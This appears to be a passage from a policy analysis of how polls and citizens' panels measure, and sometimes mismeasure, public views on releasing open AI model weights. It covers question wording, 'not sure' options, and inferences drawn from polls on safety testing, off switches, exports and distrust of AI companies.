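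A pollster can also make the public appear to accept open release by asking people to choose between "release after safety tests" and a total ban. The result would accurately report their choice between those two options, but it would not show that they accept release as it happens now, often without any independent test.

### Whether to allow "not sure"

People use a "not sure" option when a question offers one. In July 2025 the Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 American registered voters whether AI posed a serious threat to national security. Forty-one per cent said yes, 23 per cent said no and 36 per cent were not sure. Counting only people who took a side would raise the share saying yes from 41 to 64 per cent, and support for the ban in AIPI's first data-centre pair from 57 to 73 per cent.

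Leaving out a "don't know" option makes both sides look stronger than they are, because people with no view pick one anyway. These extra answers may not split evenly, since undecided people may choose whichever option sounds more careful. Including the option also has a drawback, as some people with a mild preference will choose it to save effort. For polls on model weights, including it is clearly better, because the share of people with no view is one of the most useful things a poll could measure.

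"Not sure" is also different from a view in the middle. Dreksler and colleagues give the example of a British government survey in which the largest group, 43 per cent, thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, while 28 per cent thought the risks were greater and 14 per cent thought the benefits were. The last two figures alone would suggest a public twice as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic, and would leave out the most common answer. A question on open release needs a separate option for the corresponding middle group, which would include everyone whose answer depends on the model or on a test.

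### A survey that briefs people before asking

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tries to deal with non-attitudes by informing respondents first. From 30 July to 7 August 2025 it surveyed 1,202 American adults, who took about 20 minutes each. They read what AI is, what people use it for and why some worry about it. For most proposals they then read arguments for and against, and rated how convincing each was. Finally they scored the proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable", and said whether they favoured or opposed it. Experts from each side had reviewed the text, according to the programme's press release, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

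One proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, to pass a test before general use. Respondents read five arguments for it and five against. Between 77 and 84 per cent found each supporting argument convincing, and between 59 and 69 per cent found each opposing one convincing. Finally, 79 per cent favoured the proposal and 20 per cent opposed it, almost the same as in the programme's 2024 survey, when 81 per cent were in favour. Answers made up on the spot might vary more, so the stability is encouraging, although the same briefing could also sway people the same way twice.

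On the 0-to-10 scale, only 70 per cent scored the proposal above 5, so about nine points of the headline 79 per cent came from people who found it just tolerable or worse. Almost nobody skipped the final question, which had no visible middle option. A poll on open weights could use the same scale to separate enthusiasm from reluctant acceptance.

The method has its own weaknesses. In the section on testing, the supporting argument came first in every pair, so respondents always read an opposing argument last, and the survey did not measure whether this order affected their answers. The response rate was 7.9 per cent, and people willing to read for 20 minutes may be unusually interested in policy. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, respondents could not question an expert or hear from one another.

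The survey's six proposals covered testing, audits, disclosure of training data, two rules on deepfakes and a treaty on autonomous weapons. None concerned open release, but the format would suit a question on weights well because respondents could learn what people can do with downloaded weights before giving an opinion.

### Three questions a pollster could ask

All three questions below would follow the same short description.

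> Some companies let anyone download a complete copy of their AI models. People who download a copy can change it and use it in private, and the company cannot take it back. Other companies keep their models on their own computers. People use those models over the internet, and the company can see what they do and cut off their access.

The description avoids "weights", "open" and "source", and mentions no company or country. "In private" and "see what they do" will both appeal to people worried about their data and alarm people worried about criminals. "Cannot take it back" leans towards caution, but respondents who didn't know that a release can't be undone would be judging a different policy.

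> **1.** Before today, how much had you heard or read about whether AI companies should let anyone download their models? *A lot; some; a little; nothing at all.*

This question shows how many of the later answers are likely to be non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no real opinion. It is about what people have heard, because asking whether they "understand" the issue would tempt them to overstate their knowledge. The pollster should publish the later results separately for those who answer "nothing at all". If that group leans heavily one way and everyone else is evenly divided, the wording probably accounts for much of that group's lean.

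> **2.** Think of AI models as capable as the best ones available today. Which of these comes closest to your view?
> - The law should let companies offer these models for anyone to download.
> - The law should let companies do this only after a model passes independent safety tests.
> - The law should not let companies do this.
> - I don't have a view.
>
> Which would be your second choice?

Each policy begins with "the law should", so none sounds more official than the others. The pollster would reverse their order for half the sample. The word "independent" keeps people from thinking companies would test themselves, but it also makes the middle option more attractive, and some people will choose it as the safe answer. The follow-up addresses both this problem and the data-centre problem. Once people have ranked the three policies, anyone can work out how many prefer a ban to each alternative,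 and no sponsor can pick the pairing that suits it.

> **3.** Some people say that letting anyone download these models helps researchers find faults and stops a few large companies from controlling AI. Others say that it helps criminals, who can remove the safety features and use the models for cyberattacks. Should the law stop companies in this country from letting anyone download these models, or should it leave the decision to the companies? *Stop them; leave it to the companies; not sure.*

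Each side's argument is one sentence that makes two claims and names an opponent people already distrust. The question mentions cyberattacks rather than bioweapons because they are a serious harm but less likely to overwhelm the other side's argument. It includes "in this country" because a national law could not stop a foreign company from publishing weights, but it omits that explanation, which would give one side an extra argument. "Leave the decision to the companies" states the alternative to a ban, which people would have to imagine if asked only whether they support or oppose one.

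A random third of the sample should see the case for openness first, another third the case against it first, and the rest no arguments. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 4.4 points, so a poll with fewer than 3,000 respondents would detect only large effects.

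## Inferring views on open release from polls on testing, shutdown and exports

Hardly any polls since 2024 have asked Americans about open weights, so both sides cite polls on other subjects. Opponents of open release can cite large majorities who favor safety testing, an off switch and keeping powerful AI from China, while supporters can cite similar majorities who distrust the companies behind the leading closed models. Most of these polls are sound on the questions they asked, but it is doubtful that they show what people think about open weights.

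### What independent pollsters found in 2026

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from its randomly recruited panel from 24 to 28 September. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 per cent called the pace too fast and 8 per cent too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent said the pace was too fast in February, and Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that six in ten registered voters said so in January. But someone who thinks AI is moving too fast could either support or oppose publishing weights.

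About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey also thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Just under half said the same about competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults in the same week, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. When asked to choose, 81 per cent put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation and 14 per cent put innovation first, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful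 systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

One Quinnipiac question is more relevant to the dispute over weights. Fifty-two per cent of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so. The more common concern, misuse by people, is also the main objection to open release. But Quinnipiac did not ask whether open or closed models make misuse more likely.

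Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a late-June survey of 3,488 adults that covered rivalry with China. In it, 43 per cent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and 22 per cent said it was not too important or not at all important. Only 12 per cent thought the United States was more advanced than China, 36 per cent thought China was ahead, and 33 per cent were not sure.

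These attitudes seem fairly stable. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports interviews with 1,320 adults in June and July, 1,241 of whom had also taken part in February and March. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65 per cent in the first round and 68 per cent in the second, a difference within the margin of error. Individuals' expectations of AI's impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64 between rounds, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers and 0 no consistency. People who made up their answers on the spot would not be that consistent. But respondents may not give the subject much thought. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought human extinction from AI was likely, while 6 per cent named AI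 as one of their two most important issues.

### What advocates' polls add

Advocacy groups have asked more specific questions. In June 2026, AIPI surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in web panels, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. AIPI reports that 86 per cent agreed and 6 per cent disagreed that "the most powerful AI systems" should have a guaranteed off switch. A bill requiring safety tests before the most powerful systems are released was supported by 71 per cent and opposed by 13 per cent. Support was 65 per cent for a formal review before release and 59 per cent for testing by government experts. Controls on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries were supported by 64 per cent.

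The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters from 8 to 10 May for the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), commissioned by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. In the poll, 71 per cent wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, 17 per cent preferred voluntary testing by companies, and 12 per cent wanted companies to release systems without any testing standards. Because the sample was entirely Republican, these figures do not represent the views of the whole country.

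On 7 May, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about AI for the Institute for Family Studies, a family-policy think tank. *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order to Protect Americans* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 82 per cent wanted the White House to vet AI systems for safety, 4 per cent did not, and 14 per cent were neutral. Trump voters were more supportive than Harris voters (90 per cent to 79 per cent), perhaps because they trusted the White House to do the vetting.

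The advocates' results on testing look credible despite who sponsored them. Quinnipiac, which has no position to promote, found more support for independent standards than AIPI found for any of its testing proposals. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey in which 80 per cent wanted the government to keep safety and data-security rules even if that meant slower development.

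The most relevant figure on exports comes from an older poll, an AIPI survey of 1,040 Americans in late June 2024. TIME reported that 63 per cent thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, while 14 per cent disagreed.

### How far an indirect answer has to stretch

Each inference below assumes that people who gave a particular answer would also oppose open release. If *s* per cent gave that answer and nobody else opposed open release, opponents would be a majority only if they made up a fraction greater than 50/*s* of that group.

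| Answer given | Share who gave it | How many of them must also oppose open release |
|---|---|---|
| The most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 86% | More than 58% |
| The law should require tests before release | 71% | More than 70% |
| Exporting powerful models to adversaries should be illegal | 63% | More than 79% |

This is a little too strict, because some of the remaining people may oppose open release for other reasons. But AIPI's 2023 polls, the one early chance to compare direct and indirect questions, suggest caution about inferring views from indirect questions. The cautious side had a much smaller lead on open sourcing than on general questions about regulation.

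### The off switch

An opponent of open release could argue as follows:

1. Most voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems.
2. A developer cannot switch off weights that other people have downloaded.
3. Most voters would therefore oppose publishing the weights of the most powerful systems.

The first premise has the highest level of support but rests on the least demanding question. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a single sentence and saw no argument against it. In the same survey, they read the critics' case before answering about testing, and support was 15 to 27 points lower. The gap may partly reflect the subject, since an off switch sounds like an obvious precaution.

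The second premise is true of the developer, but the statement did not mention developers. The AI Policy Institute acknowledges in its report that the statement did not specify a mechanism, and lists several things an off switch could be, including controls on specialised chips, withdrawal of access to a model, and cutting the power or network connection of a data centre. Cutting the power would also stop any open-weight model running there. The two preceding statements in the survey were about losing control of AI and building systems smarter than humans, so many respondents were probably picturing a machine that disobeys the people running it. The operator of a downloaded model can turn it off, just as the operator of a closed model can.

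The word "guaranteed" is the best support for the inference. Nobody can guarantee to stop a model once copies are on unknown machines in many countries. A voter who took the word literally, and knew that downloaded copies can't be recalled, would have a good reason to oppose publishing the weights.

That voter might still decide that the benefits of openness were worth the loss, but AIPI did not ask about this trade-off. Two other items in the survey show how much a choice of policies can matter. Eighty-two per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Yet when asked to choose between safety guardrails and a temporary ban on building more powerful systems until research had shown them to be safe, 66 per cent chose guardrails and 21 per cent the ban. At least 48 per cent of voters (82 + 66 − 100) therefore agreed with the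 strict principle but picked the milder policy. Their answers could be consistent, because a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than people. Still, it is risky to infer support for a ban, including a ban on publishing weights, from agreement with a principle.

The meaning of "most powerful" is also uncertain. Two months before the survey, Anthropic had given Claude Mythos, a model able to find and exploit flaws in widely used software, only to vetted partners. The phrase could mean the models at the front of the field, which excludes open-weight models as long as they trail closed ones, or models above a certain level of ability, which may already include open-weight models. Hedlin cites an estimate that open models lag by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. At that rate, they would match the best models of June 2026 between October 2026 and January 2027.

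Most respondents were probably not thinking of open models. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90 per cent of 1,690 adults had heard of ChatGPT, but only 31 per cent had heard of DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers of open-weight models. "Meta AI / Llama" was recognised by 67 per cent, but that item combined Meta's consumer chatbot with its downloadable models.

The 86 per cent could shrink to a minority in a few steps. If four in five of these voters think the developer must hold the switch, four in five of those would count published models among the most powerful, and four in five of those who remain would put the switch ahead of the benefits of openness, then only 44 per cent of all voters (0.86 × 0.8³) would oppose release on this ground. The four-in-five figures are invented, but no poll has measured the real ones.

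### Testing before release

The inference from testing starts from a better-supported premise. Every poll above that asked about safety checks or standards found a majority in favour. Polls found majorities both with and without counterarguments, and among voters of both parties. Developers publish some open-weight models without any independent test, so an opponent of open release might conclude that most Americans reject it.

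That conclusion goes too far, because these respondents reject releasing the most advanced models without tests and would object to an untested closed model for the same reason. A voter who wants testing could be happy for the weights to be published afterwards. The polls do count against publishing the most powerful models immediately and without conditions. Only 12 per cent of the Republican voters chose release without testing standards, and adding the supporters of voluntary testing brings the total to 29 per cent. This narrower inference needs fewer extra assumptions than the others drawn from these polls.

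Still, a testing rule could be harder for open models to meet than for closed ones. The host of a closed model can pass a test partly because it has filters and can close accounts. Once the weights are public, anyone can train the refusals away, so a sensible tester would examine what the model can do without them. The bill in AIPI's survey called for tests to ensure that systems "cannot be weaponized by bad actors". Few capable open models could pass if that wording were taken literally, but most might pass easily if the tests failed only models that reached some level of serious danger. The 71 per cent who supported the bill could therefore have been endorsing either a near-ban on powerful open models or a formality, and they could not have known which from the question.

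Americans for Responsible Innovation asked whether, if national security experts found that a new system posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat, the government should have the authority to delay its public release "until those risks are addressed". Eighty-one per cent of Republican voters said yes and 8 per cent said no. This is good evidence that these voters would accept delay for a model known to be dangerous. But the question assumed that experts had already found the danger, whereas people who argue about open weights often disagree about whether a given model is dangerous at all. The question also left "addressed" undefined. The host of a closed model might address a risk with better monitoring, while a developer that wants to publish the weights would have to remove the dangerous ability or wait for defences to improve. None of these polls included a question about a model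 that is safe only while its developer controls it, which would be needed to infer views on open release.

### Exports to adversaries

The argument from exports is the simplest. Most Americans would make it illegal to export powerful models to adversaries, and publishing the weights makes them available to everyone, including those adversaries, so most Americans should oppose publication. The second premise is true, and the first has also held up, since 64 per cent of respondents supported export controls in June 2026 after reading a case for and a case against.

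People may not think of publication as a kind of export. "Export" suggests a sale or shipment to a particular buyer, and blocking one does Americans little harm beyond the lost business. Blocking publication would also keep the model from American universities, start-ups and hospitals. Someone could therefore consistently oppose exports but accept publication because it gives Americans access. For an export answer alone to imply a majority against open release, almost four in five of the people who gave it would have to view publication the same way as exports.

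AIPI's June survey came closer to measuring this trade-off. Asked which goal should have priority, 71 per cent chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage. Seventeen per cent chose giving developers freedom to innovate and bring the benefits of AI to the public. This helps the opponents' case, because the question sets security against something like openness. But the first option combines two aims. Brookings and other supporters of open weights argue that American open models protect the country's advantage, so some supporters could have chosen it too. The second option, freedom for developers, includes the freedom to keep a model closed.

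In the 2024 survey, 75 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach that would prevent the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use. This question is closer to the issue of releasing weights than a question about exports is. But the only other option was to move as fast as possible to be first with extremely powerful AI, so a voter who just disliked the race would have chosen caution. TIME gave no percentage for a question on open-source AI, so readers cannot tell whether the scepticism it reported came from a direct question or from an inference like this one.

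The argument is weakest for American models that perform worse than the leading open-weight models, many of which come from China, because they would add little to what Chinese users can already download. It is stronger for an American model well ahead of anything published, which would give an adversary substantial new capabilities. The export question does not distinguish between these cases. It also has no bearing on whether Americans should be allowed to download Chinese models, which concerns imports.

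Fear of China is not a reliable sign of support for restricting weights. Quinnipiac found that 69 per cent thought it important to stay ahead of China, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), and both sides of the dispute over weights say their policy would achieve this. When pollsters ask people to choose between regulation and staying ahead, most tend to choose regulation. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that in April a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Those voters would presumably be unmoved by the claim that America must publish weights to compete, but they could still favour publication for other reasons.

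### The opposite inference, from distrust of AI companies

Supporters of openness can make a similar argument. Most Americans distrust AI companies and think large technology firms have too much power. Publishing weights lets other people use, inspect and adapt the technology, whereas closed models leave that power with the firms. Supporters can then infer that most Americans would favor open release.

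The first premise is as well supported as any finding on testing. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none. CBS News found that large majorities thought AI companies encourage people to use AI partly to gain more power for themselves. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports that in June 52 per cent of registered voters considered Big Tech the greater threat to the country's future, while 47 per cent chose big government. With 1,002 respondents, that lead is too small to rule out a tie, but in 2019 big government was ahead by 58 per cent to 35.

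The most specific poll was commissioned by an interested party, the Little Tech Association, which represents about 200 smaller technology companies. YouGov interviewed 1,275 adults for it in July 2026. According to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026), 71 per cent said large technology companies had too much power and 2 per cent said too little. About a week before the results came out, the association wrote to the government urging it not to ban access to Chinese open models. The poll's published findings cover antitrust law, which 68 per cent wanted agencies to use against technology companies and 3 per cent did not, but they include nothing about open models.

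By the same arithmetic as before, more than 70 per cent of the people who think these companies are too powerful would have to favour open release to produce a majority on that ground alone. But people can distrust the companies without seeing open release as the remedy. Distrust could even lead them to oppose it, because the company still decides what to release and when, and fewer than one in five of YouGov's respondents trusted Big Tech to manage the development and deployment of AI. A person who does not trust a firm to run a model safely may not trust it to judge whether the model is safe to release. Open release is also not obviously a policy against Big Tech, since Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all signed the industry letter in favour of open weights.

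When pollsters ask who should be in charge of AI instead, people tend to name independent experts or regulators. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that independent experts outside both government and industry were the most trusted to regulate AI. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found that adults would rather have scientific bodies and national regulators decide how AI develops than the companies. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports a Harris poll in which 74 per cent of voters favoured regulation by a bipartisan agency. At least 60 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents (74 + 86 − 100) both distrusted the leaders of AI companies and wanted independent safety standards.

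Distrust of government strengthens the argument for open release. In Fox's January poll, 63 per cent lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and CBS found that two thirds doubted government policy would ensure AI was used appropriately. Nearly half of YouGov's respondents trusted no institution to manage AI. If no authority is trustworthy, spreading the technology widely becomes more attractive because it depends less on any one of them. But people who trust no authority may equally want to slow AI down, as more than three quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents did.

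"Control" is another word that both sides can use. AP-NORC's respondents wanted AI under human control, which sounds like support for restriction. Microsoft and the other signatories of the industry letter say open weights give Americans greater control over the technology they rely on. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that 86 per cent of business owners and senior executives agreed that full ownership and control of the AI systems, data and models they use should be a priority. A customer of a closed service cannot own the model, so this is one of the better indirect signs of demand for weights. But the figure comes from businesses rather than the public, and the article does not give the sample size. A private licence to hold the weights might satisfy many of these firms without a public release.

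Concerns about privacy and cost might also lead people to favour open release. Ninety per cent of YouGov's respondents were concerned about how large corporations collect and use their data, and a model run on a person's own computer need not send data to a company. But most people do not run models at home and would still depend on a company to run them. None of these polls asked whether AI services are too expensive. The closest question was in the first round of the Annenberg survey, where 38 per cent expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility costs and 14 per cent a good one. Open-weight models use electricity too, so worry about utility bills does not clearly favour open release.

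## What citizens' panels and deliberative polls on AI have said about openness

No citizens' panel or deliberative poll on AI appears to have asked participants whether developers should let anyone download a powerful model. Asking them could show what people would think about open weights after hearing both sides, which polls on testing, exports and trust in companies cannot show.

This finding is best supported for three exercises with detailed final reports: the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) from Switzerland, and the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) from the United States. A search of all three for "open source", "open weights", "release" and "access" finds no recommendation for or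 against publishing models. The search for the UK's People's Panel on AI covered four of the organisers' bulletins, including the one with all the recommendations. The search for the Collective Intelligence Project's later Global Dialogues covered summaries of the results but not every question. The finding for the consultation before the 2025 Paris summit and the deliberative polls by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab is based only on their general subjects, so they may have included a question on weights.

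Participants did support openness in two other senses, and this support is easy to mistake for support for open release. One is transparency, meaning that people can find out how a system works, what data it learned from or why it reached a decision. The other is public or shared AI, where a government, a university or a group of organisations funds or controls a model. Neither requires releasing the weights publicly. A health service, for example, could own a model and keep its weights private. Releasing weights also doesn't guarantee transparency, since a company can publish them without disclosing any training data.

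### Who took part and what they heard

| Exercise | Who ran it | Participants | Length | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, England, 2023 | Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data | 12, by stratified random draw from over 490 volunteers | A two-hour call and four days | Give a verdict on AI and recommendations to government, industry and others |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | Belgian foreign ministry | 60, by lot from 1,170 people who accepted an invitation | Three weekends | Say how AI should develop in Europe, and what to focus on for five years |
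| Assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | EPFL AI Center, with the University of Geneva | 40, by weighted random draw from 177 volunteers | Four days | Choose the main issues and make proposals |
| Risk ranking, United States, 2023 | Collective Intelligence Project, with OpenAI | 1,000, matched to the census | Online, over two weeks | Rank ways to finish a sentence about making AI safe |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Collective Intelligence Project | About 1,000 in each round with a published sample size | Online sessions of 15 to 60 minutes | Varied by round |

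Of these, only the Swiss assembly is known to have briefed its members on open models. On the first day, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center explained how AI works, what data, computing power and energy it needs, and what issues open models raise. The organisers did not publish the content of the talk, so it is unclear whether it covered both the benefits and the risks of publishing weights.

Members then grouped the issues into eight clusters and narrowed these to five: the role of the state, access and education, work, the traceability of AI's outputs, and responsible practices. Open models were not among the five. This is mild evidence that members had more pressing concerns, but they could keep only a few issues and proposals, so they may still have had views on open models. Members chose between some proposals by vote, but the organisers did not publish the counts.

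In Belgium, the organisers left out any description of how AI and its components work because they considered citizens' expertise to be "social and human, not technological" and wanted to avoid technical details that might soon be out of date. Members tried out 15 applications of AI, chose their own themes and heard experts respond to their questions. This format suited a general discussion of AI's place in society, but it made open release unlikely to come up, because that choice is hard to discuss without knowing that a model consists of files a developer can publish or keep private.

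The UK panel coincided with the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and its members attended the AI Fringe, a series of public events in London that week. People argued fiercely about open source at both the summit and the Fringe, according to a Politico newsletter reproduced by OpenUK (2023), an industry body for open technology. On 2 November the Fringe held a half-hour session on open source with speakers from GitHub and OpenUK, advertised in OpenUK's *Striking the balance* (2023). The panel's programme for that day, in Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023), included sessions on work, the role of different institutions and the protection of democracy, but not the one on open source.

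The panel's main funder was the Mozilla Foundation, part of an organisation that later signed the industry letter in favour of open weights. The panel's recommendations do not mention open source, as they probably would if Mozilla had steered the agenda towards its own cause. Members were more interested in whether people should discuss what is good for society before turning to the technology, a question they raised during a session at the Fringe (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3*).

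None of these groups matched the population exactly. A random draw can balance age or education among volunteers, but it still leaves out people who never reply. In Switzerland, 177 of the 7,000 people who received a letter (2.5 per cent) were willing and able to attend for four days. In Belgium, 7.2 per cent of the 16,200 people invited accepted. The Belgian organisers also deliberately over-represented young people, and 38 per cent of members were aged 16 to 24. The British organisers recruited from a list of people who had already agreed to receive such invitations (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1*).

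### Support for transparency

All these exercises produced some support for transparency. The UK panel's seventh recommendation was that everyone involved in AI act "with transparency at all times". Its example was a "black box flight recorder" for AI models, which would protect intellectual property but let people share it openly when something went wrong (Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). Most information would then stay private until there was an accident, whereas publishing the weights would give away one of the developer's most valuable assets at the start. The recommendation therefore fits closed models at least as well as open ones.

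The Belgian panel suggested that the European Union should be able to check the datasets used to train AI models. A developer could meet this demand by showing the data only to officials, but not by releasing a model's weights while keeping the training data secret. The Swiss assembly proposed an independent body to audit whether providers and users of AI follow good practice, which would also apply to both open-weight and closed models.

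The highest-ranked statement in the American exercise was about making sure that people "understand fully what they are and how they work". Supporters of open weights could cite this, since researchers can study a published model more closely than a closed one. But six participants who met OpenAI staff to discuss the results asked for explanations in plain language. One wished the company would show the public "the engine", partly because he had just learned that a chatbot does not usually update its weights after a conversation. A good public guide would have helped him more than a file of weights.

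In *Democracy and AI* (2025), the Collective Intelligence Project reports that Global Dialogues participants across countries also strongly favored transparency, explanation and recourse (the ability to challenge a decision). The finding is therefore about the treatment of people affected by AI, and has little bearing on who may download a model.

### Support for public or shared AI

The Belgian panel came closest to arguing that open weights prevent a few firms from controlling AI. Members wrote that monopolies in AI development were unsustainable and a possible danger to democracy, and gave OpenAI as an example of a company where power and knowledge are concentrated. If Europe invested in its own AI, they wanted an approach where "knowledge is shared as much as possible", so that several companies would have it.

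However, members were thinking of European companies. They asked the EU to protect its knowledge properly, and they preferred several companies to a single champion partly because a foreign buyer could take over the champion and its knowledge would be lost. Publishing the weights would share that knowledge with American and Chinese competitors too. Members also suggested that the EU invest in AI through its own projects or by buying stakes in companies. These proposals support shared and partly public AI within Europe, but none of them addresses whether everyone should be able to download it.

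The panel's conclusions about the economy were among its least settled. Members voted on each of nine key messages and approved all of them almost unanimously, with a few abstentions and votes against. But one member asked whether the message about the economy belonged in the report yet, and another thought the panel knew too little to give the subject its own section. The published text carries a disclaimer that members had not arrived at a fully developed vision, and it recommends a separate citizens' panel on the subject. An advocate who quotes the line about shared knowledge should mention these reservations.

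The Swiss assembly asked politicians for lasting public funding for AI research and development. It gave as examples the federal universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, and "the Apertus project". Apertus is a language model that Swiss public institutions, including EPFL, released in 2025 with weights that anyone can download. No other panel has come as close to endorsing an open-weight model.

Still, the proposal is about funding. The assembly's report names Apertus without describing it, and members may have liked it because it was Swiss or because universities were in charge. A survey of 734 residents before the assembly suggests that the second reason matters, since 57 per cent had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, against 10 per cent for technology companies. Apertus is also much less capable than the models in dispute, so a member could support it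 and still want the weights of the most powerful models kept private.

EPFL also had an interest in this proposal, since it would be one of the first to benefit from the funding. It had convened the assembly and supplied an expert for the main briefing. In an exit survey, participants rated the neutrality of EPFL's team at 9.8 out of 11, so they evidently did not feel pushed. But participants may not notice an argument or an alternative that nobody mentioned.

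Both panels also called for wider access to AI. The Belgian members wanted a right of access throughout Europe, which they said depended on everyone having the internet. The Swiss members wanted to "democratize access to AI", and under that heading they proposed public education, expert advice and social events. In both cases, access means being able to use AI with confidence. A free chatbot on a company's servers could provide that without anyone publishing weights, so "access" is an especially misleading word to search for when looking for views on open weights.

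### The passages closest to a view on downloads

In one sentence of the Belgian report, members warned that "free access" to AI makes it easier for hostile countries to misuse it. They expressed concern about misuse but did not call for a ban on open release. They wanted Europe to protect itself with a common cyber defence, and suggested no limits on what developers may publish. They may have meant downloadable models by "free access", but the phrase could equally refer to free chatbots or to the lack of any controls on who uses AI. Elsewhere, they observed that AI was relatively accessible to everyone, with no training required, which sounds more like a description of chatbots.

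The panel also suggested that Europe should be able to force companies to remove an AI system from the European market if someone misuses it or it breaks European rules. This would be difficult to apply to open weights, because only the host of a closed model could fully comply. A member who wanted complete removal would therefore have a reason to oppose publishing weights. As with the off switch in the AI Policy Institute's poll, though, nobody told members about this consequence or asked them to weigh it against the benefits.

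In the United States, "open source" appeared among the things participants ranked, but the published results contain very little about what they thought of it. Participants saw two statements at a time, each naming something that would help keep the public safe from AI, and chose the one that mattered more to them. They could also add their own. The final pool had 136 statements, 92 written by staff at the Collective Intelligence Project and 44 by participants. The website scored each statement by how often it won and lost, and staff then sorted the statements into 15 categories.

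One category, "Ecosystem", covered monopolies, arms races and the role of open source. It contained six statements and came seventh by average score. That average doesn't show what people thought about open source, because it includes statements on the other subjects. Separate scores for each statement wouldn't show this either. A statement in favour of open release could lose because people opposed it, or because they agreed with it but cared more about child safety. The method measures priorities, and measuring the share of people for or against open release would require a question that offers both sides.

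The ranking is more informative about what people feared. Among the categories about specific risks, misuse scored highest. The two lowest-ranked statements overall favoured getting rid of regulation and letting AI speak freely. But the third lowest, with a score of 35, was that AI models are dangerous and "should be regulated like nuclear weapons". A statement calling for sufficient regulation scored 66. Participants seem to have wanted moderate regulation. The organisers had removed statements they could not act on, including one that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all, so the pool may have under-represented the strictest views.

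Participants ranked the statements without a prior briefing. Except for the six who joined the discussion with OpenAI, the exercise resembled a survey more than a citizens' assembly. Andresen (2023) wrote in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, an article for OpenAI's online forum, that the exercise would inform release criteria. Since OpenAI mostly offers closed models, this could simply mean deciding when a new product is ready for customers.

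Members of the UK panel raised concerns relevant to both sides of the debate over open weights. At their first meeting, they asked whether AI could "get into the wrong hands". On the final day, they said they would have liked the summit and the Fringe to pay more attention to the power that technologists hold, and to practical safeguards against AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. Concern about technologists' power often leads people to favour open weights, while concern about weapons often leads them to oppose open weights. A facilitator could have used the two concerns to start a discussion of release, but nothing in the bulletins suggests that this happened.

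### Changes of view during deliberation

Deliberation made people more favourable towards AI in both countries where attitudes were measured. The Belgian organisers gave members the same questionnaire at the beginning and end. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement with "I trust artificial intelligence" rose from 2.6 to 3.8. Worry about AI's development fell from 3.5 to 2.8, and the belief that it threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The Swiss participants also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end, a statistically significant change.

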